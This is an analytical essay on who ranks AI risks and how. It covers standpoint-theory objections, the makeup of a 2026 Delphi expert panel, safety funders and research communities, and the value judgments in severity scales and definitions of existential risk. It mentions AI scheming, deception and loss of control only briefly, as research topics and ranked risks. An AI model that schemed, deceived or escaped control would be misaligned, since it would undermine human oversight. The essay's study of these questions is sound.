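Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, report two common criticisms of standpoint theory. Critics say that the theory must treat the members of each oppressed group as sharing one essential identity, and that it automatically credits them with superior insight. Disagreement within a group seems to support both criticisms. If some labellers consider their work exploitative and others consider it the best job in town, they cannot all have superior insight into whether it is exploitative.

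Standpoint theorists can reply that they are describing a tendency. Suppose 70% of the people whom a benefits office has wrongly accused can work out what triggers its software, but only 40% of the officials who use it can. If a panel asks one claimant and one official, there is a 42% chance that only the claimant is right and a 12% chance that only the official is. The claimants have an advantage, but a panel that always sided with the claimant would be wrong in about 22% of the cases where only one of them is right. The panel would do better to ask several claimants. If it asked three who had not influenced one another, the chance that at least two were right would be about 78%.

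A second objection is that oppression destroys knowledge as well as creating it. Toole reports the philosopher Lidal Dror's point that oppressed people can suffer from false consciousness, or have motives not to see their situation clearly. A labeller who needs the job may prefer to believe that the images don't affect her. An academic interviewed in Persuasion's *You Just Won't Understand* says that scholars in this field are well aware of such damage, and that their work rarely treats oppression as a source of pure virtue. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, goes further and says that a critical standpoint was always meant to interpret marginalised people's beliefs in the light of ideological distortion, not simply accept them.

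This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to use. If a belief counts as part of a standpoint only once someone has corrected it for ideology, a panel needs to know who corrected it. If a theorist dismisses the contented labellers as deceived just because they disagree with her, no testimony could count against her view. A panel could avoid this by applying tests that don't depend on what the group concludes, such as whether it has collected cases, compared them and considered other explanations.

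*Automating Ambiguity*, by Abeba Birhane, uses Black feminist thought to look at AI from the perspective of the people it affects most. Birhane also audits large image datasets that researchers use to train and test AI systems, and one of her audits led to the withdrawal of the Tiny Images dataset. Starting from those people's perspective may have helped her decide where to look, but anyone could check the offensive labels she counted, whatever their position.

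### Whether exposure is enough

In a 2023 article, Dror distinguishes two explanations for the advantage in knowledge that standpoint theory attributes to oppressed people. One is that oppressed people tend to have more relevant experience and stronger motives to understand their situation. This advantage is contingent, because other people could gather the same evidence and care as much about it. The other is that living through oppression gives knowledge that nobody else could have, even in principle. Dror accepts the first explanation and rejects the second, except for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like.

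On Dror's view, exposure explains much of the knowledge that standpoint theorists attribute to oppression. A lawyer who has handled forty wrongful arrests caused by face recognition may know more about how the matches go wrong than a man who was arrested once. The man will probably know more about how frightening the arrest was, which matters if the panel is rating severity.

This poses little threat to standpoint theorists. Toole already allows outsiders to achieve a standpoint, so the remaining dispute is about the advantages that come directly from a social position. For a panel choosing whom to consult, that dispute matters mainly when exposure and oppression don't coincide, as in the lawyer's case. A panel that can see who has been exposed to a harm can invite those people directly. Otherwise, social position may serve as a proxy, as Cardiff University's blog post *Zetetic standpoint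 epistemology* notes ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry"). The post finds epistemic reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people, but leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference.

Some writers make a much stronger claim, that socially dominant people cannot escape serious limits on what they can know about oppression they don't experience. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It follows from two premises in the literature: only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and people without that standpoint face such limits. Tilton finds clear support for the first premise in Collins, who describes Black women's angle of vision as "unavailable to others". Harding explicitly rejects that premise.

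Tilton argues that the strong thesis is implausible and gives privileged people an excuse for ignorance. One of her examples is the philosopher Kate Manne, who explains in a book about misogyny that she concentrates on women like herself because she would inevitably write badly about other women. A panel ranking AI risks in California could similarly leave out the harms of data labelling on the grounds that it is in no position to judge them, and present the omission as humility. On Dror's view, by contrast, privileged people's ignorance of oppression is often their own fault, so the panel would have no excuse for not asking about those harms if it could have found out.

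### The version that the objection needs

Critics of a ranking may ask for several different changes, and they need stronger premises for some than for others:

| What critics ask the panel to do | What they need to show |
|---|---|
| Examine its own assumptions | What people know depends partly on their social position |
| Consult affected people about the harms they experience | These people tend to have evidence about those harms that the panel lacks |
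| Let their organisations help to write the list and the severity scale | By reflecting together, they have learned how the harms arise, and the panel has not |
| Replace its ranking with theirs | They are better judges of the whole order, and the panel could not learn enough from them to correct its own |

The modest premise in the second row is enough to justify consultation. It doesn't assume that every affected person is right or that outsiders can't learn. Dror's and Toole's accounts support it equally well, because it requires only exposure. A panel can test it by checking whether consultation turns up cases that the panel's own sources missed.

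Consultation can reverse a ranking even if nobody consulted has a view on the tail risk, as the health workers' reports did in the first worked example. The more likely the tail risk is, the more missed harm consultation has to reveal. In that example, the ranking reverses only if the panel missed more than two-thirds of the deaths from the present harm when the tail risk's likelihood is 0.3%, or more than nine-tenths when it is 1%.

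The third row needs the achievement thesis, and it covers only people who have done the collective work. A labellers' association that has documented hundreds of cases has a good claim to help write the entry on data work, and a stronger one than a single labeller who happens to know a panel member, even if she is worse off than the association's leaders.

Severity may need a further premise, because comparing harms is partly a moral judgment. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, formulates the claim that marginalised positions can give some moral epistemic advantage, and discusses a man who went hungry during a long prison sentence. It seems reasonable to trust the man on how bad such hunger is, but he may have no special insight into whether it is worse than dying in a pandemic, and a ranking has to make such comparisons. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint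 Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression can also give an affective advantage, one that involves emotions. Such an advantage would probably bear more on severity than on likelihood.

Replacing the ranking requires far more. Even if the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis were true, privileged people would be limited only in what they can know about oppression, and it would not follow that labellers know better than virologists how likely an engineered pandemic is. Critics would have to claim that the affected people's advantage covers the whole list, including events nobody has experienced, and that the panel could not learn what it needed by listening, since otherwise it could correct its own ranking.

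There may still be a case for replacing the panel. If its members refuse to read reports that bear directly on the ranking, whoever appointed them has good reason to dismiss them. That reason rests on their conduct, and it would be just as good if the reports came from wealthy people. The new panel would still need someone who understands data work and someone who understands pandemics.

The objection therefore needs only the modest version of standpoint theory to support most of what critics reasonably want from a ranking. Defenders who reply that social position cannot settle how likely an unprecedented event is have not answered this version, because it is not about that likelihood.

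## Who makes the rankings

Critics say that a narrow group of people ranks AI's risks. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues reported a ranking from a Delphi study, a survey in which anonymous experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and the supplement counts them by region, gender and employer, so outsiders can check whether the criticism applies to this panel.

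### The Delphi panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited participants in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a self-nomination form online, and approached others through professional networks. To qualify, someone needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a government agency or a think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 who qualified, 228 met both criteria.

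Under these rules, a labeller who has sorted violent images for ten years does not qualify, but a university researcher who has spent two years studying labellers probably does. If people gain knowledge through exposure, the researcher may be a good source on data work because she has heard from many labellers. But her knowledge is second-hand, and the labeller could join the panel only by becoming some kind of researcher herself.

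| Region | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% |
| Asia | 17 | 8% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% |
| Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% |
| Other | 1 | under 1% |

The rows add up to 211, so the supplement gives no region for 61 members of the panel. Saeri and colleagues report that 79% of their experts came from Europe or North America, but that is a share of the 211. The share of the whole panel would be 61% if the other 61 all came from elsewhere and 84% if they all came from Europe or North America, so most of the panel came from those two continents either way. Two experts from Africa and three from Latin America are too few to show whether people there see the risks differently.

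Men made up 68% of the panel and women 26%. Saeri and colleagues say this imbalance is common in AI, and that men gave 90% of the responses to some other surveys.

The employer figures give the critics less support. Of the 227 experts whose employer the supplement lists, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people, or 4%, worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The complaint that company executives and technologists dominate the conversation does not fit this panel, although a complaint that professional researchers dominate it would.

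The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the collection or analysis of the data. Two of the many co-authors work at the bank, and the panel rated finance as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI, but it is hard to see how a bank would gain from one ranking of the 24 risks over another.

A more serious concern is who chose to answer. In the two of its four recruitment channels where the team could track responses, it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. The team itself warned that volunteers might be unusually worried, and a hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If half of the 826 were worried, and 30% of the worried people replied but only 10% of the rest, the overall response rate would still be 20%, but three-quarters of the respondents would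 be worried people.

Saeri and colleagues add that experts rated the severity of risks only in fields they claimed to know, where their concern may be greatest. If this concern raises every estimate by about the same amount, the probabilities are too high but the order of the risks is still right. The order is affected only if specialists' concern raises the estimates for some risks more than others.

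### What the panel concluded

The experts answered between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over the study's five levels of harm, the worst of which counts as a catastrophe. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds they could see how others had answered and read their anonymous comments. They also received AI-generated summaries of those comments, so a language model had some small influence on which arguments they noticed.

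These five risks had the highest average severity if nothing changes:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with mitigation | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
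| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

Power centralization, which the study defines to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, is almost level with weapons, while AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones did not reach the top five. This complicates the objection, because critics might expect a mostly male panel from rich countries to put rogue machines first and social harms last. The experts gave AI with conflicting goals roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes and 9% with mitigation. The five risks that stay above 10% even with mitigation are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

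The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list rather than just their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have stood out more to them, or that the severity scale does not capture something they care about.

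Critics can still object. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, the smallest group for any risk, and people who specialise in a harm may rate it highly. The panel also worked from a fixed list of 24 risks that someone else had drawn up. It could rank power centralization higher but could not divide it into the kinds of power that people in Lagos or Manila might worry about separately.

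### Other people who rank risks

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, draws on a narrower profession but recruits more widely within it. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, so a researcher could qualify with a paper on faster image recognition. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety papers made up 6.4% of the total in 2025, a larger share than ethics papers. At least 87% of that year's papers were therefore mainly about something else. A survey of researchers who publish at these conferences would collect the opinions of people who know how AI systems work, most of whom do not study the harm those systems cause.

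Governments use the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a guide to which risks matter, though it does not score them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists 96 authors for the January 2025 edition in its bibliography. They include Deborah Raji, known for audits that exposed bias in face recognition, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent sceptics of claims about superhuman AI. Thirty-three of the 96 sit on an advisory panel, to which 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one member. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are among those governments, so the panel has more African nominees than the Delphi study has identifiable African experts.

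A government's nominee may know little about the people whom AI harms in her country, and a seat on an advisory panel does not guarantee influence over the text. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias and fairness. That seems too strong, since Saeri and colleagues cite the same report for threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. Three of the report's 96 authors also co-authored the Delphi study, so agreement between the two is not quite independent evidence.

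The teams that set capability thresholds inside AI companies are the hardest to examine. Their frameworks generally don't include a table of the teams' regions and employers, as the Delphi study does for its participants. Silva and Oduro write that the companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or community consultation. Most of the frameworks cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, or their staff may have read the same papers and moved between the same employers. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception because its framework includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, which triggers a review by an independent ethics committee. This shows that a company can put a present harm on its list without outsiders, though nothing requires it to.

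### The research communities behind the panels

Panel organisers usually invite people who already belong to a professional network. Ahmed and colleagues describe one such network in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They study how this community forms through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

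Their introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what she reads there and goes on to build language models at a technology company. Later she realises that the same community is shaping how journalists and policymakers think about AI. No one in this story discriminates against anyone, and both the student and the people who advised her are sincere. But by the time an organiser invites her to estimate the probability of extinction, she and the other guests may have learned to think about it from the same authors.

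*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws two worries from this ethnography, that the community depends heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a harsher criticism, that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and related movements have made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. But of the Delphi experts whose employers are listed in the supplement, 45% worked at universities, so an insular safety community can't account for that whole panel.

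Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from each field, used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442. In 83.1% of collaborations, the co-authors belonged to the same field. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when they reassigned the field labels at random.

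Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that a few individuals hold the two fields together. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of AI co-authorship, in which a few people write with a great many others. The fields also overlap, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom.

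The divide could still affect a panel recruited through nominations, as the Delphi study's partly was. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations are with other safety specialists. If ten of them each nominated three collaborators at random, about 22 of the 30 nominees would be safety specialists. An organiser who started with ten ethics researchers and used the same method would get a different panel.

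AI ethics and AI safety papers cover different topics. Silva and Oduro found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers, and that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Their definitions explain part of this gap. They classed research on discrimination as ethics and research on misalignment and catastrophic risk as safety, so a safety-related paper about race might have counted as ethics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes a much broader safety field, in which researchers have many motives and existential risk is only one concern. What panelists have worked on therefore matters more for a ranking than whether they are labeled ethics or safety researchers.

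### Who pays

Most of the known money for AI safety comes from a few philanthropic organisations. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It does not publish every grant, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gives for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, and its writer does not know the nonpublic total. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is the main donor to another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* counts about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, of which 86%, or about $29 million, was for AI.

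These donors are wealthy technologists, as critics say, and they are open about their reasons. In a call for proposals reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving says rapid progress in AI could plausibly lead to humanity's extinction or permanent disempowerment, but acknowledges that scientists still debate the nature and extent of such risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund aims to reduce global catastrophic risks and strengthen humanity's long-term resilience.

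Several funders often support the same organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety laboratory, announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025. The principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by the AI companies' industry body. Some other funding is hard for outsiders to apply for. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises large donors privately.

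Ahmed and colleagues show how quickly one donor can enlarge the field. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into it through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community it had helped expand survived.

Donors probably fund people who already share their concerns, and this evidence does not show that they pay for particular estimates. Those people then gain jobs, publications and experience, which the Delphi study counted as qualifications. A donor who never speaks to the panel can therefore influence who is eligible for it. A community group that has documented wrongful benefit cuts for years without a grant may have no member who qualifies as an expert under the rules.

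Some evidence counts against the criticism that these donors neglect the poor, though. *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the programmes GiveWell recommends, which mostly fight disease and early death in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion, although Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off. In July 2026 it also invited proposals on AI's risks and benefits for the global poor. *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice of that call from the Israeli university Technion, gives the example of helping emerging economies whose labour markets AI disrupts. This evidence answers the accusation of indifference better than the complaint about who decides, because a donor can care about poor people's health without consulting them about AI.

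### What the composition of a panel can prove

Data on the makeup of the respondents can show who answered and, combined with the eligibility rules, who could not have answered. Defenders of the rankings rightly point out that these data cannot prove the answers wrong.

A different mix of experts might have changed the order of the top five risks, because their average ratings are so close together. The supplement to the Delphi study does not split the ratings by region or gender, but a hypothetical split shows how small the disagreements could be. Suppose that the 79% of experts from Europe and North America rated dangerous capabilities 0.10 points above false information, and that the remaining 21% rated false information 0.14 points above dangerous capabilities. The panel's average would still put dangerous capabilities ahead by 0.79 × 0.10 − 0.21 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 points, which is the published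 gap. If each group had counted equally, false information would have led by 0.02 points. A risk near the bottom of the list would need much larger disagreements to reach the top.

A panel of like-minded people also has less information than its size suggests. When whatever makes one expert's estimate too high tends to make the others' too high as well, their errors are correlated, and averaging does not cancel them. If *n* equally accurate experts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) experts with unrelated errors. For a panel of 272:

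| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI risk are correlated, but people who read the same forums and work for organisations with the same donors probably share some mistakes. This gives critics an argument about likelihood that doesn't depend on standpoint theory. If the correlation were 0.1, ten outsiders would provide about as much information as all 272 panel members, provided each was as accurate as a panel member and their errors were unrelated to the panel's and to one another's. The outsiders would need to be competent and educated by different people, but not poor or oppressed. Adding ten more experts from the same circles would raise the panel's equivalent number of independent experts only from 9.68 to 9.69.

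## What a ranking counts as severe

Before a panel can estimate how likely a severe harm is, someone has to decide which harms are severe. This decision can reorder a list of risks as much as a change in the probabilities can, but it gets less attention because readers mostly see the finished scores. In the Delphi study, the 272 experts estimated probabilities using a severity scale supplied by the research team.

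### The Delphi scale

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to consider ten areas of harm. The five material areas are deaths and injuries, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, other property and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and damage to people's rights, democracy and privacy. Descriptions called anchors defined each of the five levels. The team adapted them from earlier work, including a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. Because the areas include unequal treatment and civil rights, the scale can count wrongful arrests, which a scale limited to deaths and financial losses would miss.

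The anchors for the top three levels in two of the areas were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A loss of $50 billion has no level on the scale, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and financial catastrophe begins at $100 billion. In the first draft, catastrophe began at $10 billion. During pilot testing, in which six experts thought aloud while using the scale, the team concluded that this was too low because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. It raised the threshold for catastrophe but did not extend "severe" to fill the gap.

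Raising the threshold had a practical purpose, because a scale can't separate risks that have all reached the top. But it also settled a question about values. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is an enormous loss could say that the pilot had found several in progress, while the higher threshold suits people who think a catastrophe must be out of the ordinary. It also matters whether experts added up losses over the study's five years, because a harm that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by the end.

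The anchors also imply exchange rates between lives and money. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million. The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The original threshold implied $10,000 per death. Keeping the rate at $1 million per death would have required a financial threshold of $1 trillion. A risk that mostly causes financial losses can therefore reach the top level more easily than one that mostly kills people.

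Saeri and colleagues did not intend these rates. They give "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, as an example of a doubtful anchor, and say it might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think fixing the problem would take a separate Delphi study just to agree on a scale.

Averaging the levels causes a different distortion. A risk that is certain to kill 200 people scores 4 out of 5. A risk with a 40% chance of killing 100 million people, and otherwise negligible harm, scores only 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, although its expected deaths are 40 million. Human extinction would score 5, the same as a little over a million deaths. This part of the method understates extinction, so it can't be the reason if rankings exaggerate it, as some critics think.

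The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. An expert could have reached that figure by considering only financial losses, though newspaper readers may imagine mass death. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The forecasters were not the same people as the Delphi experts, so the definition explains only part of the difference. Even within the Delphi study, small changes to the anchors could have moved individual risks across the 10% line.

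AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed, is the clearest case where a definition determined a result. It was one of the 24 risks, but none of the ten areas covers harm to an AI system. The team told experts to adjust the human rights anchors and use those, which many found difficult. AI welfare received low ratings, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as a judgment that it is unimportant. They add that the scale probably undercounts harm to animals, and that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change. A panel could have cared a great deal about AI welfare, animals or gradual social change and still have given them low scores.

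### Value judgments in "existential risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), which examines three standard definitions of existential risk. Two come from philosophers. Nick Bostrom's covers the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The third covers the loss of a large fraction of expected value. All three measure severity by what the future would lose, so they exclude a disaster that kills many people but leaves the long-run future intact.

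Cremer and Kemp trace this to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for people to develop into enhanced or even digital beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, whoever has it, so they count a happy life that never begins as a loss. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best effect on the far future.

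These beliefs affect the arithmetic of a ranking. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate, at the low end of the range, that 10¹⁶ people could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. Counting them lowers the probability at which extinction outranks 10,000 certain deaths from one in 800,000 to one in a trillion (10⁴ ÷ 10¹⁶). No panel could reliably tell one in a trillion from zero, so anyone who accepts this way of counting has ranked extinction first before the panel meets.

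The beliefs also affect which futures count as disasters. Bostrom's typology of existential catastrophes includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect most people to find odd.

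Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then decide what its "potential" is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also argue that Ord relies on his own values, for instance by counting a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They prefer Bostrom's openness about his values, which lets readers see his assumptions and reject them.

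Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are unrepresentative is thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey covered public views on extinction or the far future. Few people probably hold all three beliefs, but this is a guess, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct.

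The criticism applies to some AI risk rankings more than others. The Delphi experts looked only five years ahead and scored harm to people and institutions, so they didn't have to decide how much future generations matter. However, funders and survey designers often group extinction with a permanent loss of human power. People who agree about how bad extinction would be may disagree about how bad losing power would be, since that depends on what life under powerful AI would be like.

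Cremer and Kemp propose separating four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the causes of global catastrophes, and the causes of extinction. The first two are mainly philosophical, while scientists can study the last two without settling what makes a future good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, and to ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction instead of whether it is "an existential risk". They would also put the resulting policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

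### How effective altruists replied

When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she described 28 drafts, more than 20 reviewers, and senior scholars who tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, replied that he was excited to fund such criticism, and the head of EA Funds, a grant-maker, said much the same. Another commenter wrote that whoever predicted the funders' anger had not spoken for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. These replies are good evidence of what the funders wanted, but researchers who wrongly expect punishment may still keep quiet about a definition they dislike.

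One of the critical commenters thought the paper tackled too much at once, made assertions where it needed arguments, and ignored the replies that techno-utopians had already given. The commenter also noted that it did not discuss how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a fair point about severity, since the people who longtermists think would lose most from extinction cannot attend an assembly. The defence was that the paper listed unanswered questions and did not try to refute the approach, and that nobody expects other papers in the field to answer every possible objection.

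The most useful exchange began with Cremer and Kemp's claim that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not see why a future without industry would be abhorrent. A commenter on the forum answered that a future in which 48.6% of infants and children die is abhorrent, and someone else replied that this depends on one's moral code. The first commenter seems right, since nobody needs transhumanism or longtermism to object to the deaths of nearly half of all children. But this objection is about the children who would die, so a ranking could count their deaths without considering humanity's potential.

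### What counts as harm in research papers

Silva and Oduro looked for hidden values in published research. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's 2003 argument that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity itself and places Black and Indigenous people outside it, which she calls the "overrepresentation" of Man. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety repeats this, so that harm to the people who stand for humanity counts as catastrophe while harm to Black people counts as bias. They set out three expectations and said in advance what would count against each. For example, they would have given up the first if race-focused research had risen alongside safety research at mainstream conferences.

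Their language model used the titles and abstracts of the 69,290 conference papers, which date from 2020 to 2025, to sort them into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. It kept 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers. A second, more detailed pass removed those in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, and the model recorded whether each abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

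To check the labels, they ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers:

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a possible safety or ethics paper? | 98% | 0.89 |
| Is safety or ethics more than a side note? | 85% | 0.46 |
| Does the abstract mention harm to people? | 85% | 0.70 |
| Does it name Black communities? | 100% (rounded) | 0.91 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the second row, most papers passed, so two models that guessed "yes" most of the time would have agreed on about 72% of them. The models agreed on 85%, which is 13 of the remaining 28 points, so kappa is 13 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.46. The counts of safety and ethics papers are therefore less certain than the labels for race.

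One of the two researchers then judged all 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them (73%). On race, the researcher sided with the labels in 30 of 35 cases. No second person judged the disagreements, and nobody checked the papers on which both models made the same mistake.

Of the eight safety papers that mention race, six treat it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. About 10% of the ethics papers (442) mention race.

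Silva and Oduro admit that their definitions partly guarantee race research will be classified as ethics, and say they rely instead on measures that do not depend on the classification. But one of those measures, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because the definitions already exclude most papers about racial bias from the safety category.

The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of 254 papers that focus on race, across all classes, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training, which safety researchers use to make models behave well, harm speakers of African American English. These papers present this failure of safety methods as an ethics problem.

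About 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people, but this gap is harder to interpret. The study defines ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, so most ethics papers would almost have to mention them. The model was also told not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, which builds the critics' own view of harm into the measure. A paper about preventing a pandemic that could kill millions might therefore count among the 89% of safety papers that mention no harm to people.

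The model read only titles and abstracts, so it missed any discussion of race that appeared only in the body of a paper. This affects both classes, but probably safety more, because a technical paper may test for racial bias without mentioning it in the abstract.

All three of Silva and Oduro's expectations held, but the conference papers would look much the same if safety researchers thought racial harm just as serious as misuse and left it to colleagues who knew more about it. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They did not measure severity, so the papers can't establish this. Interviews with researchers, or a comparison of how they rate harms of equal size to different groups, would test that conclusion more directly.

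Their data also weaken the common complaint that work on extinction takes attention from present harms. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about the topics closest to catastrophe: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling AI systems, and 1 on biological risk. Most of the rest are about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Over the same six years, the conferences published about nine times as many race-focused papers as papers on these four topics. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

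Crowding out could still have happened elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the research on catastrophic risk may appear. Researchers may also work on understanding models because they fear a catastrophe. A count of papers also doesn't measure the grants or politicians' time that critics such as Riedl worried about.

### Which harms make a company act

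According to Silva and Oduro, most company safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination that would trigger extra safeguards. Under such a framework, a model could perform worse for Black users, or put them at a disadvantage in housing, employment or the courts, and the company would not have to do anything. Besides NVIDIA, they name the AI company Cohere as an exception, because its framework covers harm in non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

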